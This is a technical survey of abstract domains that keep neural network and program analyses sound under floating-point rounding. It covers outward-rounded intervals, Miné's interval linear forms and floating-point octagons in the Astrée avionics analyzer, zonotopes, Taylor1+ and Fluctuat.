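# Abstract domains for neural network analysis that stay sound under floating-point rounding

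## Rounding, abstract interpretation and two meanings of soundness

A neural network verifier tries to prove a statement about a network's outputs for every input in a chosen set, for example that an image classifier gives the same label to all images within a small distance of a given image. Testing cannot prove this because even a small distance allows far too many images to run one at a time. Many verifiers instead use abstract interpretation, a theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyzer starts with a set, such as a box, that contains all the inputs and computes, layer by layer, a set that contains all the outputs. An abstract domain is a family of sets that a computer can represent, such as boxes or polyhedra, together with the rules for propagating them through a program.

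The mathematics behind these enclosures usually assumes real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds most results. Analyzers generally compute their bounds in floating point too, because exact arithmetic is slow. Rounding in either the network or the analyzer can leave an output outside the set that should contain it.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this happens in practice. They searched for inputs on which a network, run in ordinary software, broke a verifier's robustness guarantee, and they found such inputs for two verifiers. MIPVerify, which uses a commercial optimization solver, issued a false guarantee in 82 of 320 test cases. They deliberately used test images close to the limit of what MIPVerify would certify, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary inputs.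 CROWN, which computes looser linear bounds, certified none of the borderline digit images they tried, and they could mislead it only with a network built for that purpose.

### Floating-point numbers

Under the IEEE 754 standard of 1985, a floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a fraction of p bits. Its value is normally ±1.f × 2ᵉ, where f is the fraction and the leading 1 is not stored. Single precision has p = 23 and double precision has p = 52. Some authors also count the unstored bit, so Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) give 24 and 53 in their survey *Floating-point arithmetic*. The numbers are evenly spaced between consecutive powers of two, and the gap doubles at each power. In single precision the gap is 2⁻²³ just above 1 and 2 just above 2²⁴, so the integer 2²⁴ + 1 cannot be represented.

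The exact sum or product of two such numbers usually falls between two representable numbers. The standard requires the hardware to behave as if it had first computed the exact result and then rounded it in one of four modes: toward −∞, toward +∞, toward zero, or to the nearest representable number. The last is the default, and it breaks ties by choosing the neighbour whose final bit is 0. Rounding to nearest causes a relative error of at most u = 2⁻⁽ᵖ⁺¹⁾, the unit roundoff, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision. The error in the other three modes can be up to twice as large. Most proofs about floating-point bounds rely on the fact that all four modes are monotonic, meaning that if v ≤ w, the rounded v is never greater than the rounded w.

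The relative bound no longer holds close to zero. The smallest normal number in single precision is 2⁻¹²⁶, about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, and below it the representable values are evenly spaced, 2⁻¹⁴⁹ apart. A product that falls in this range can lose most of its digits or round to zero, which is called underflow. An analyzer has to cover underflow with an absolute error term, because a bound proportional to a computed result of zero would itself be zero.

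Rounding also makes addition non-associative, so the result of a sum can depend on how its terms are grouped. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate this with the terms 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ in double precision. The next representable number above 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so 2⁵³ + 1 is a tie, which rounds back to 2⁵³. Subtracting 2⁵³ then gives 0. If the two large terms are added first, they cancel exactly and the result is 1.

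| Summation order | Exact value | Double precision, to nearest | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 1 | 0 | [0, 2] |
| (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | 1 | 1 | [1, 1] |

The last column is for the discussion of intervals below. Distributivity, the rule that a(b + c) = ab + ac, fails for the same reason. A neuron computes a weighted sum, often of hundreds of terms, so its result can depend on the summation order, meaning the sequence and grouping in which the software adds the terms.

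### Pushing a set through a network

A small network, adapted from an example in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), illustrates how abstract interpretation works. It has one input x and two neurons, y₁ and y₂, which both compute ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The set of outputs the network can produce is called the concrete set. When x ranges over [−1, 1], this set is the line segment of points (t, t) with t between 0 and 1, because the two outputs are always equal.

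The interval domain, the simplest abstract domain, stores only a lower and an upper bound for each variable. It therefore needs a rule, called an abstract transformer, that maps the interval for x to an interval for ReLU(x). Because ReLU never decreases, the rule can simply apply it to both bounds, so [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)], which here is [0, 1]. Applying the rule to both neurons gives the abstract set, the square [0, 1] × [0, 1]. The square contains the whole segment and many other points that the network never outputs, such as (1, 0).

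Those extra points are permissible. A transformer fᵃ for an operation f is sound if, for every abstract set A,

{ f(x) : x ∈ A } ⊆ fᵃ(A),

so that no real behaviour is missing. Sound transformers compose into sound transformers, which is why a designer can treat a network one operation at a time. For a weighted sum Σ cᵢxᵢ the interval rule adds up the smaller of cᵢlᵢ and cᵢuᵢ to get the lower bound, and the larger of the two to get the upper bound.

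Because of the extra points, the analysis can fail to prove something true. If the bounds on the scores of two classes are [0.1, 0.2] and [0.3, 0.4], every input belongs to the second class. If they are [0.1, 0.2] and [0.15, 0.4], the intervals overlap and the analyzer can't conclude anything, since the overlap may consist entirely of spurious points. The analyzer compares two computed bounds to decide, so when they are nearly equal, a rounding error in either can turn "unknown" into a false proof.

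### Intervals with outward rounding

An analyzer that stores its bounds as floating-point numbers must round them as well. The safe policy is outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Write RD(v) for the largest floating-point number not above v, and RU(v) for the smallest not below it. Then

- [a, b] + [c, d] gives [RD(a + c), RU(b + d)];
- [a, b] − [c, d] gives [RD(a − d), RU(b − c)];
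- [a, b] × [c, d] gives RD of the smallest and RU of the largest among ac, ad, bc and bd.

Take any x in [a, b] and y in [c, d], and let R be whichever rounding mode the program happens to use. Monotonicity gives

RD(a + c) ≤ R(a + c) ≤ R(x + y) ≤ R(b + d) ≤ RU(b + d).

The interval contains the machine's result. It also contains the exact sum x + y, because RD(a + c) ≤ a + c ≤ x + y, and a similar inequality holds for the upper bound. Repeating the argument for each operation extends it to a whole expression, as long as the analyzer follows the program's own summation order. In the first row of the table, for example, [0, 2] contains the exact value 1, the result 0 of rounding to nearest, and the result 2 that rounding toward +∞ would give.

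Miné (2004), in *Relational Abstract Domains for the Detection of Floating-Point Run-Time Errors*, points out that an analyzer does not need to know the program's rounding mode if it always assumes the worst case in both directions, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This helps because a system call can change the mode while the program runs. The analyzer may also use a coarser number format than the program, but a finer one is unsound. For example, a program that computes 2²⁴ + 1 in single precision obtains 2²⁴. An analyzer working in double precision represents the sum exactly and returns the interval [2²⁴ + 1, 2²⁴ + 1], which does not contain the program's actual result.

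### Lost relations, and why algebra does not restore them

Even without rounding, intervals lose precision because they do not record relations between variables. Suppose the small network has a third neuron, z = y₁ − y₂. Its value is always 0 because y₁ and y₂ are equal, but interval subtraction uses only their separate ranges, both [0, 1], and returns [−1, 1]. The lecture slides *Non-linear and Floating-Point Abstractions* (Miné, 2014) give the example of 2V − V with V in [a, b], for which interval arithmetic returns [2a − b, 2b − a], three times the true width. In a deep network, all neurons in a layer depend on the same inputs, and the excess width can grow from layer to layer.

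Relational domains address this by storing constraints that link variables, such as bounds on X − Y, or by writing several variables as expressions in shared symbols. Their precision comes from algebraic simplification. Simplifying 2V − V to V uses distributivity. Deriving X − Z ≤ c + d from X − Y ≤ c and Y − Z ≤ d uses associativity to regroup the terms so that Y cancels.

The inference is invalid for rounded differences. Miné's slides give the example X = 10²², Y ≈ 10³⁸ and Z = −10²². In single precision, neighbouring numbers around 10³⁸ are about 10³¹ apart, so X − Y rounds to −Y and Y − Z rounds to Y. Both constraints hold with c = −Y and d = Y, so the domain infers X − Z ≤ 0. The true difference is 2 × 10²² (the slides misprint it as 10²³).

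Outward rounding would not have helped here, because the sum c + d = −Y + Y is exactly 0 and the analyzer made no rounding error. Its mistake was to apply a law of real arithmetic to values that the program had already rounded. *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* describes a need to bridge the gap between the ideal structures for which relational domains are designed and the concrete execution. Miné does this by replacing each floating-point expression with an interval linear form before the relational domain applies any algebra. An interval linear form is a linear expression over the reals whose interval coefficients are wide enough to absorb the rounding.

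### Two sources of rounding, two guarantees

Two rounding errors need to be controlled, and Miné's slides treat them as independent problems. The first is the analyzer's own rounding. Exact rational arithmetic would eliminate it, though Albarghouthi warns that numerators and denominators can grow very large during a computation. Outward rounding contains the error with less computation. The second is rounding in the deployed network, which remains even if the analyzer computes exactly, so an exact analysis that ignores it would not describe the network that actually runs.

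Abstract interpretation guarantees soundness only relative to a chosen mathematical description of the program, as Urban and Miné (2021) stress in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*. A neural network can be described in two ways, so soundness has two meanings. An analysis is sound for the real-valued network if its bounds contain every output of the network evaluated in exact arithmetic. It is sound for the executed network if its bounds contain every output that the floating-point implementation can return. Szász and colleagues call the first theoretical soundness and the second practical soundness. They treat the real-valued network as a function f(x), while the executed network also depends on an environment, which comprises the number format, the hardware, the software optimizations and the order of operations. If the environment behaves randomly, the executed network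 can return different results for the same input, and the bounds must contain all of them.

Neither guarantee implies the other. In the three-term sum, the interval [1, 1] from the second row of the table contains the exact value, 1, but not the 0 that a program returns when it adds from left to right. The interval [0, 0] would contain the program's result but not the exact value.

The second row was computed with correct outward rounding, so soundness for the executed network has to be split further, according to whether the summation order is known. If it is known, the analyzer can follow it, and outward rounding in the network's own format gives bounds that contain the executed result. If the order is unknown or varies from run to run, the bounds have to hold for every order that might occur, and Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed along a single order can fail for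 another. This distinction also resolves an apparent conflict in the literature. Urban and Miné report that complete verifiers, those that always reach a verdict, are typically sound only over the reals, whereas incomplete ones are often sound for floating-point arithmetic as well. Szász and colleagues state that no verifier they know of is practically sound in general. Their claim concerns environments whose summation order the verifier does not know, while Urban and Miné's does not specify an order.

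Which case applies depends on the deployment. A single processor thread that adds from left to right has a known order, but the order is less certain in much deployed software. *TAO* (2025), which presents a protocol for checking neural network computations up to a tolerance, attributes run-to-run variation to non-associative sums, fused operations and scheduling. It also mentions measurement tools, such as FPRev, for reconstructing the order of accumulation from outside. Boldo and colleagues add that the arithmetic of machine-learning hardware is often not clearly documented, so researchers have to infer it from specially designed numerical tests.

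The 82 witnesses reflect the same variety. Jia and Rinard tried five ways of computing the convolutional layers, with 64 cases for each. Matrix multiplication on a graphics processor yielded 8 witnesses, and the Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger numerical error, yielded 32. Winograd replaces the convolution's sum with a different formula, so bounds that hold for every summation order may not cover it. Jia and Rinard therefore ask anyone who claims that a verifier is sound under floating-point arithmetic to state which inference implementations its results cover.

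## Miné's interval linear forms and the avionics analyzer

Antoine Miné developed interval linear forms for Astrée, an analyzer that teams at the École Normale Supérieure and the École Polytechnique built with Airbus to check flight-control software. Astrée was designed to prove that a program never overflows, divides by zero or performs an invalid operation such as 0/0. It raises an alarm at every operation it cannot prove safe, and engineers have to inspect each alarm by hand. In his doctoral thesis on this work, *Domaines numériques abstraits faiblement relationnels* (2004), Miné points out that an analyzer that clears 99% of the operations in a large program may still leave thousands to inspect.

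In his 2004 paper on floating-point run-time errors, Miné needs only the range of values that each variable can take. He explicitly sets aside accuracy, meaning how far a computed result is from the exact one. *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) accordingly places the work among tools that bound variables without computing the rounding error in a result. A neural network verifier can also use such ranges. Its bounds on the class scores have to allow for rounding, but it doesn't need to know how much of their width comes from rounding.

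Miné's model treats rounding and underflow as normal, and treats overflow, division by zero and invalid operations as errors that halt the program. Variables therefore never hold infinities or NaNs, and every value is a real number representable in floating point. Once linearization has replaced the program's rounded expressions with interval linear forms, a domain designed for sets of real points can enclose sets of floating-point values.

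### The linearization rules

An interval linear form is an expression i₀ + i₁V₁ + … + iₙVₙ, where the V's are program variables and the i's are intervals. Once the variables have values, the form evaluates to an interval. Adding two forms adds their coefficients variable by variable, and multiplying a form by an interval multiplies every coefficient.

The rounding terms come from a bound on the error of a single operation. Let p be the number of fraction bits in the program's format and m the smallest positive number in that format, which is 2⁻¹⁴⁹ in single precision. If the exact result r does not overflow, its rounded value differs from it by at most

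2⁻ᵖ|r| + m

in any of the four rounding modes. The first part is the relative error and the second allows for underflow. Rounding to nearest would justify half this bound.

For a sum x + y, the error is at most 2⁻ᵖ(|x| + |y|) + m. Absolute values are not linear, so Miné encloses the relative part of the error in another interval linear form. The form ε(l) is l with each coefficient [a, b] replaced by max(|a|, |b|) × [−2⁻ᵖ, 2⁻ᵖ]. The new coefficients are symmetric around zero, so ε(l) covers the relative part whatever the signs of the variables.

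Write L(e) for the form that encloses an expression e, and put a circle around an operator to mark the program's rounded version of it. A variable V becomes [1, 1]V, and a constant c becomes [RD(c), RU(c)]. The main rules are then

- L(e₁ ⊕ e₂) = L(e₁) + L(e₂) + ε(L(e₁)) + ε(L(e₂)) + [−m, m];
- L(e₁ ⊖ e₂) = L(e₁) − L(e₂) + ε(L(e₁)) + ε(L(e₂)) + [−m, m];
- L([a, b] ⊗ e) = [a, b]·L(e) + [a, b]·ε(L(e)) + [−m, m];
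- L(e ⊘ [a, b]) = L(e)/[a, b] + ε(L(e))/[a, b] + [−m, m], if [a, b] does not contain 0.

The multiplication rule requires one factor to be a plain interval. When both factors contain variables, the analyzer replaces one with the interval of values it can take, which Miné calls intervalization. It does the same to a divisor that contains variables. For other non-linear operations, such as square root, it can intervalize the argument and apply an interval version of the operation.

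Intervalization can soundly replace either factor of a product with its interval, but the choice affects precision. Miné (2007), in *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, gives the example XY − XZ + Z, with X in [0, 1], Y in [0, 0.1] and Z in [0, 0.2]. The expression interpolates between Y and Z, so its true range over the reals is [0, 0.2]. Replacing X with [0, 1] in both products gives [0, 1]Y + [0, 1]Z, whose range is [0, 0.3]. Replacing Y and Z in the products instead gives the range [−0.2, 0.3], which is no better than plain intervals. The weighted sum in an ordinary neuron avoids this problem because its weights are constants.

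### Theorem 1 and the fallback to intervals

Theorem 1 of the 2004 paper is the soundness result. If interval evaluation of the expression e finds no possible run-time error, the linearization does not fail, and every variable lies within the interval the analyzer holds for it, then the value the program computes for e lies in the interval obtained by evaluating L(e) over the reals at the same variable values.

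The proof is by induction on the structure of the expression. If L(e₁) and L(e₂) enclose the computed operands x and y, then L(e₁) + L(e₂) encloses their exact sum, and the remaining terms of the addition rule cover the rounding error. The same argument applies to the other operations.

Linearization fails when the analyzer's own arithmetic overflows while computing a coefficient. Such an overflow is not evidence of an error in the program, so the analyzer falls back to the plain interval result without raising an alarm. If interval evaluation finds a possible error in the program, the analyzer raises an alarm and assumes that the assigned variable can hold any finite number. It passes the linear form to the relational domain only if linearization succeeds and interval evaluation finds no possible error. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet et al., 2003) describes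 an earlier version of linearization that ran only after an error-free interval evaluation.

Theorem 1 covers only the rules, so the code that implements them could still have a bug. A later C analyzer, *Verasco*, addresses that risk with a proof, checked in the proof assistant Coq, that the analyzer itself is sound, including its treatment of IEEE 754 arithmetic.

### A worked example

Take the single-precision assignment Z = X ⊖ (0.25 ⊗ X), with X in [−1, 1], and write δ for 2⁻²³. The constant 0.25 is exactly representable, so the multiplication rule gives

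L(0.25 ⊗ X) = [0.25 − 0.25δ, 0.25 + 0.25δ]X + [−m, m].

Subtracting this from X leaves [0.75 − 0.25δ, 0.75 + 0.25δ]X + [−m, m]. The subtraction also rounds. Its first operand, X, contributes [−δ, δ]X. The second contributes 0.25(1 + δ)[−δ, δ]X + [−δm, δm], and possible underflow adds another [−m, m]. The total is

L(Z) = [0.75 − 1.5δ − 0.25δ², 0.75 + 1.5δ + 0.25δ²]X + [−(2 + δ)m, (2 + δ)m].

The coefficient of X stays within about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ of 0.75, so |Z| is at most about 0.7500002. Plain interval arithmetic subtracts [−0.25, 0.25] from [−1, 1] and gets a bound of 1.25.

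Under the rules, the constant term here is twice the smallest positive number, or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Miné instead prints 2.35 × 10⁻³⁸, twice the smallest normal number, which is larger but still sound.

The simplification fails if the program splits the computation into two statements, Y = 0.25 ⊗ X and then Z = X ⊖ Y, because the analyzer then treats X and Y as unrelated. Miné therefore has the analyzer store the form last assigned to each variable and substitute it into later expressions. When the program changes a variable, the analyzer discards the stored forms that contain its old value. A neural network similarly splits its computation into layers, each defined in terms of the one before. DeepPoly's backsubstitution later applied the same idea to whole layers.

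### The program's format and the analyzer's format

The p in the rounding terms comes from the floating-point format of the program under analysis. Miné's rules allow the analyzer to store its own coefficients in any format, rounding them outward, and a finer format only makes them tighter. The implementation in the Parma Polyhedra Library, BUGSENG's *linearize 8hh source*, has separate names for the "analyzed" format and the "analyzer" format.

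Plain interval arithmetic does not allow this freedom, as the sum 2²⁴ + 1 showed, because its outward rounding has to cover the program's rounding too. Linearization handles the same sum correctly even if the analyzer works in double precision. For X ⊕ Y in single precision the form is

[1 − δ, 1 + δ]X + [1 − δ, 1 + δ]Y + [−m, m].

At X = 2²⁴ and Y = 1, the exact sum is 2²⁴ + 1, and the rounding terms add slightly more than 2 on either side. The resulting interval, from just below 2²⁴ − 1 to just above 2²⁴ + 3, contains the program's result, 2²⁴.

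The explicit terms also cover double rounding on older Intel processors, which could compute a double-precision sum in an 80-bit register and round it again when storing it in memory. The result can differ from a single rounding, and one cannot tell from the source code where the second rounding occurs. In the thesis, Miné shows that the form remains sound if p describes the lowest precision at which the program may execute the operation. The variable types in the source code usually determine that precision.

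The analyzer may add its own intervals in any order, but the linear form it derives depends on the order of operations in the program. In (A ⊕ B) ⊕ C, the terms A and B pass through two roundings and C through one, so A and B receive wider coefficients. Regrouping the sum as A ⊕ (B ⊕ C) gives the wider coefficients to B and C.

A linear form derived for one summation order may not contain the result of summing in another. Suppose the analyzer linearizes a double-precision sum of 1, 1, 1 and 2⁵³, added in that order. The coefficient of the last term is [1 − 2⁻⁵², 1 + 2⁻⁵²], and the form evaluates to an interval from about 2⁵³ + 1 to about 2⁵³ + 5. If the program instead starts with 2⁵³ and adds each 1 separately, rounding to nearest discards every 1, and the result is 2⁵³, which is outside the interval. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees a sound analysis of the executed network only when the linearized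 expression adds terms in the same order as the network.

### Floating-point octagons

Theorem 1 lets an analyzer use any relational domain over the reals that accepts assignments and tests written as interval linear forms. Miné adapted the octagon domain, which stores constraints of the form ±X ± Y ≤ c. It is more precise than the interval domain and requires much less computation than general polyhedra.

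An octagon over n variables is a matrix of upper bounds. Closure combines them to derive implied constraints, such as a bound on X − Z from bounds on X − Y and Y − Z, in time proportional to n³. The octagon algorithms only add, halve and compare upper bounds, so rounding every computed bound upward keeps the results sound. Closure may use real algebra here because the constraints describe exact differences and sums of the stored values. The failed inference in the previous section came from constraints on rounded differences.

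With rounding, closure no longer produces a unique tightest matrix, so the analyzer can fail to detect that two octagons are equal or that one contains the other. For polyhedra, it is much harder to tell which way to round each intermediate result, and a floating-point version came only later.

To see how an assignment produces a constraint, take X = Y ⊕ Z in single precision with Y and Z in [0, 1]. Its form is the one given above for a sum. To bound X − Y, the analyzer subtracts Y from the form, which leaves

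[−δ, δ]Y + [1 − δ, 1 + δ]Z + [−m, m].

With Y and Z at most 1, this is at most δ + (1 + δ) + m, so the octagon receives the constraint

X − Y ≤ 1 + 2⁻²² + 2⁻¹⁴⁹.

The bound would be 1 over the reals, but the program can exceed it. If Z = 1 and Y = 3 × 2⁻²⁵, the exact sum lies between the neighbouring floating-point numbers 1 and 1 + 2⁻²³ and is closer to the second. X is therefore rounded to 1 + 2⁻²³, and X − Y equals 1 + 2⁻²⁵.

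For the range of X alone, the form gives [−2⁻¹⁴⁹, 2 + 2⁻²² + 2⁻¹⁴⁹]. Plain interval arithmetic gives [0, 2], which is tighter, because the sums of the endpoints are exactly representable. Neither method is always better, so Astrée computes both ranges and intersects them.

### Turning interval coefficients into scalars

Some domains cannot accept interval coefficients. The polyhedron domain, for example, expects a single number in front of each variable and tolerates an interval only in the constant. Miné's conversion keeps the midpoint of each coefficient and moves the remaining uncertainty into the constant. A term [a, b]V becomes

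((a + b)/2)·V + [−(b − a)/2, (b − a)/2] × (range of V).

In the example, the form for Y ⊕ Z becomes Y + Z + [−2⁻²² − m, 2⁻²² + m]. After the conversion, the error bound no longer depends on the values of Y and Z. When both are 0, the original form evaluates to [−m, m], but the converted form still allows an error of 2⁻²².

The 2004 paper presents this conversion as an untested idea, and its formula has the factor 0.5 where it should have the interval [−0.5, 0.5]. With 0.5, the constant term for Y in [0, 1] would not allow for negative errors. Miné's 2007 version has the correct interval.

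### The rate limiter

A small program from the avionics work shows why the analyzer needed relations between variables. A rate limiter makes an output Y follow an input X without changing by more than D per step. In each step the program reads X from [−128, 128] and D from [0, 16], then runs

```
S = Y;  R = X ⊖ S;  Y = X
if R ≤ −D then Y = S ⊖ D
if R ≥ D  then Y = S ⊕ D
```

Over the reals, Y stays within [−128, 128], because each new output lies between the previous output and the current input. The interval domain cannot prove this. The test R ≤ −D restricts R and D but not S, because the domain stores no relation between R and S. The analysis therefore allows S − D to fall 16 below the previous lower bound. After n steps the computed bounds are [−128 − 16n, 128 + 16n], and a long enough loop produces a false overflow alarm.

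The octagon domain records that R + S equals X, apart from rounding, so R + S is at least −128. In the first branch R ≤ −D, and D is never negative, so R is at most 0. Therefore S = (R + S) − R is at least −128, and S − D is at least −144. Subtracting D cannot raise the upper bound. The other branch is symmetric, so for any M ≥ 144, if |Y| ≤ M holds before a step, it also holds afterwards.

In the thesis, M must be at least about 144.00005 once the single-precision rounding terms are included. The 2004 paper reports that octagons prove [−136, 136] but does not show the derivation. Either range rules out overflow, since the largest single-precision number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Proving the optimal bound of 128 would require the inequality S − D ≥ S + R, which links three variables, but an octagon constraint can link only two.

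### Loops

The main loop in the avionics program runs for 3.6 million iterations, too many for the analyzer to follow one by one. Instead, the analyzer looks for a set of values that one pass through the loop maps back into itself. To find one quickly, it uses widening, which enlarges any bound that is still growing. The simplest version replaces such a bound with infinity, which would lose the rate limiter's finite range. Miné's version first tries a list of thresholds, such as the powers of two, and stops at the first that holds. If the bound must be at least 144.00005, the first power of two that holds is 256. Further passes can then tighten bounds that widening made too loose.

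Rounding inside the analyzer interferes with this search. Close to the limit, a tiny change in a bound can determine whether the next pass appears to enlarge the set. Miné therefore enlarges each unstable bound slightly more than necessary, by a fraction of the largest finite bound in the octagon. In one experiment in the thesis, the analyzer needed 86 widening passes without this perturbation and 46 with a fraction of 0.01. Only fractions of 0.01 and above produced a final set that the analyzer could confirm with one more pass. All settings gave zero alarms, so the perturbation caused no measurable loss of precision there. A feedforward network has no loop to stabilize, so its analyzers need neither widening nor this perturbation.

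### The experiment on 132,000 lines of C

Miné tested the domains on a single real program, the avionics software that the team was building the analyzer for. It had 132,000 lines of C, or 75,000 after preprocessing, and about 10,000 global variables, half of them single-precision floating-point numbers. One octagon over all of them would have required far too much computation, so the analyzer used about 2,400 small octagons, each relating 2 to 42 variables.

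The software also contained many digital filters, which compute each output from earlier inputs and outputs. Proving that their outputs stay bounded requires other kinds of constraint. The filter domains use ellipsoids for some filters and bound the output of others by a multiple of the largest input so far. They also assume real arithmetic and depend on linearization to account for rounding. The interval domain was active in every run.

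| Linearization | Octagons | Filter domains | Time | Passes over main loop | Memory | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1,623 s | 150 | 115 MB | 922 |
| yes | no | no | 4,001 s | 176 | 119 MB | 825 |
| yes | yes | no | 3,227 s | 69 | 175 MB | 639 |
| yes | no | yes | 8,939 s | 211 | 207 MB | 363 |
| yes | yes | yes | 4,541 s | 72 | 263 MB | 6 |

Linearization alone removed 97 alarms by simplifying expressions for the interval domain. Adding octagons removed another 186, while adding the filter domains instead removed 462. If these two gains had added up, 177 alarms would have remained. Using both left only 6, so 171 alarms disappeared only when both were active. Linearization also contributed to both gains, since neither octagons nor the filter domains could soundly process the program's floating-point expressions without it.

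The full analysis took 2.8 times as long as the interval analysis. Each pass over the main loop took about 63 seconds instead of 11, but the analyzer needed fewer than half as many passes. Adding octagons reduced the total time from 4,001 to 3,227 seconds without the filter domains and from 8,939 to 4,541 seconds with them, because the tighter bounds stabilized sooner.

The six remaining alarms were few enough to inspect by hand, and changing three lines of the program eliminated them without altering its behavior. According to its developers, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines long, contained no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a 2.8 GHz PC.

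These alarm counts are weak evidence of how the analyzer would perform on unrelated code, because the team had refined Astrée by tracing false alarms in this family of programs and adding a domain or strategy for each cause. The thesis reports results for larger programs from the same family. On a 400,000-line program, enabling octagons reduced the alarms from 804 to 0 and the time from 20.5 to 13.9 hours. In a separate comparison on the same program, adding linearization and the substitution of stored forms to the interval domain reduced the alarms from 282 to 0. A 9,500-line program had 8 alarms before and after the change in both comparisons.

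The thesis also contains some evidence on how much precision the analyzer loses to its own rounding. Miné had not yet found a false alarm that exact octagons would remove and floating-point octagons would not. However, rounding was unusually unlikely to change the verdicts in this setting, because an overflow check compares a bound of a few hundred with a limit near 10³⁸, whereas a neural network verifier may have to separate two class scores that are nearly equal.

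## Zonotopes and polyhedra adapted to rounding before neural networks

Miné's linearization turns a program's rounding errors into interval coefficients and passes the resulting expression to a relational domain. Eric Goubault, Sylvie Putot and their colleagues at the French research institute CEA later gave rounding errors their own symbols, so that an error can partly cancel later in the computation. Liqian Chen, Miné and Patrick Cousot kept the linearization and adapted general polyhedra to floating-point coefficients.

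### Affine arithmetic and zonotopes

Goubault and Putot built on affine arithmetic, a refinement of interval arithmetic that Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, explain in detail. It writes each quantity as an affine form

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + … + xₙεₙ,

where the coefficients are known numbers and each noise symbol εᵢ is an unknown between −1 and 1. The range of x is x₀ plus or minus the sum of the |xᵢ|. An input in [a, b] starts as (a + b)/2 + ((b − a)/2)ε, with a new symbol for each independent input.

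Variables that share symbols are related. Stolfi and de Figueiredo give the example

- x = 20 − 4ε₁ + 2ε₃ + 3ε₄,
- y = 10 − 2ε₁ + ε₂ − ε₄.

Taken separately, x ranges over [11, 29] and y over [6, 14]. But x reaches 29 only if ε₁ = −1 and ε₃ = ε₄ = 1, and then y = 11 + ε₂, which lies in [10, 12]. The possible pairs (x, y) therefore fill only an eight-sided polygon inside the box [11, 29] × [6, 14]. This polygon is an example of a zonotope, the set of joint values that a group of affine forms can take as their symbols range independently over [−1, 1]. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

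A zonotope is the image of a cube under an affine map, so applying another affine map to it gives another zonotope. Over the reals, the analyzer can compute the new zonotope exactly by applying the map to the coefficients. If V = c + dε, then 2V − V simplifies to c + dε, whereas interval arithmetic triples the width. The weighted sums in a network layer are also affine maps. Activation functions and products of variables are not affine, so the analyzer approximates them by an affine form and adds a new symbol to cover the approximation error.

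### Taylor1+ and the analyzer's own rounding

A computer has to round the coefficients, and rounding them outward does not guarantee soundness. Suppose w = 2ε and z = ε, and the analyzer rounds the coefficient of z up to 1.1. The range of z grows, but w − z becomes 0.9ε, which does not cover the true range of [−1, 1]. As Stolfi and de Figueiredo point out, an error in either direction misstates the relation between the two variables. They keep the rounded coefficient and add a new symbol whose coefficient is at least the sum of all the rounding errors. With z = 1.1ε + 0.1ε′, the difference is 0.9ε − 0.1ε′, which covers [−1, 1].

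Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot implemented this with double-precision coefficients in *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+* (2009). To add two forms, Taylor1+ rounds each sum of coefficients to the nearest double, bounds each rounding error from above, and uses the total of these bounds as the coefficient of one new symbol.

This covers only the analyzer's own rounding, because Taylor1+ models the program as if it computed with real numbers. It is therefore sound for the real-valued program but not for the floating-point program that is executed.

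Ghorbal and colleagues compared Taylor1+ with other domains, including polyhedra implemented in exact arithmetic, on two digital filters and on five steps of an iteration that computes √A for A in [16, 20].

| Domain | 2nd-order filter | 8th-order filter | √A, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [−1.09, 2.75] | [−0.20, 1.20] | [4, 4.47] |
| Intervals | no bound | no bound | [0.51, 8.44], 0.0001 s |
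| Octagons | no bound | no bound | [0.51, 7.91], 0.01 s |
| Polyhedra | [−1.30, 2.82], 0.49 s | stopped after 24 hours | [2.22, 6.56], 310 s |
| Taylor1+ | [−5.40, 7.07], 0.2 s | [−3.81, 4.81], 0.5 s | [3.97, 4.51], 0.001 s |

Polyhedra are clearly more precise on the small filter but become unusable on the larger one. The wide Taylor1+ ranges for the filters come mostly from the last stage of the loop analysis. Before that stage, the range for the 8th-order filter was [−0.27, 1.27]. The analysis in the square-root column has no such stage and is closer to that of a feedforward network. The octagon results might have been better if the library version had included Miné's symbolic simplifications.

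### Fluctuat: a real value, a machine value and their difference

The analyzer Fluctuat measures how far rounding moves a program's results from the exact ones. Putot (2013), in *Static Analysis of Numerical Programs and Systems*, traces it back to 2001 and says that Airbus and the French nuclear safety institute IRSN supported it from the beginning.

Affine forms can't describe floating-point values directly, because their algebra holds only over the reals. In *Static Analysis of Numerical Algorithms*, Goubault and Putot (2006) give the example ((x + y) − y) − x, which an affine form simplifies to 0 but which can evaluate to about −9.7 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision.

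Fluctuat therefore describes each variable by three quantities: the machine value f, the value r that the same operations would produce over the reals, and the error e = r − f. Since r and e both obey real arithmetic, affine forms can represent them, and f gets an interval. In 2006 Fluctuat still used intervals for the errors. The version that Goubault and Putot describe in *Static Analysis of Finite Precision Computations* (2011) uses affine forms for both, with one set of symbols for uncertainty in the values and another for uncertainty in the errors. For z = x ⊕ y it computes

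- r_z = r_x + r_y;
- e_z = e_x + e_y + a new error symbol, scaled to bound the rounding of r_z − e_x − e_y;
- f_z = the interval sum of f_x and f_y, intersected with the range of r_z − e_z.

The expression r_z − e_x − e_y is the exact sum of the two machine values, which is the number that the hardware rounds.

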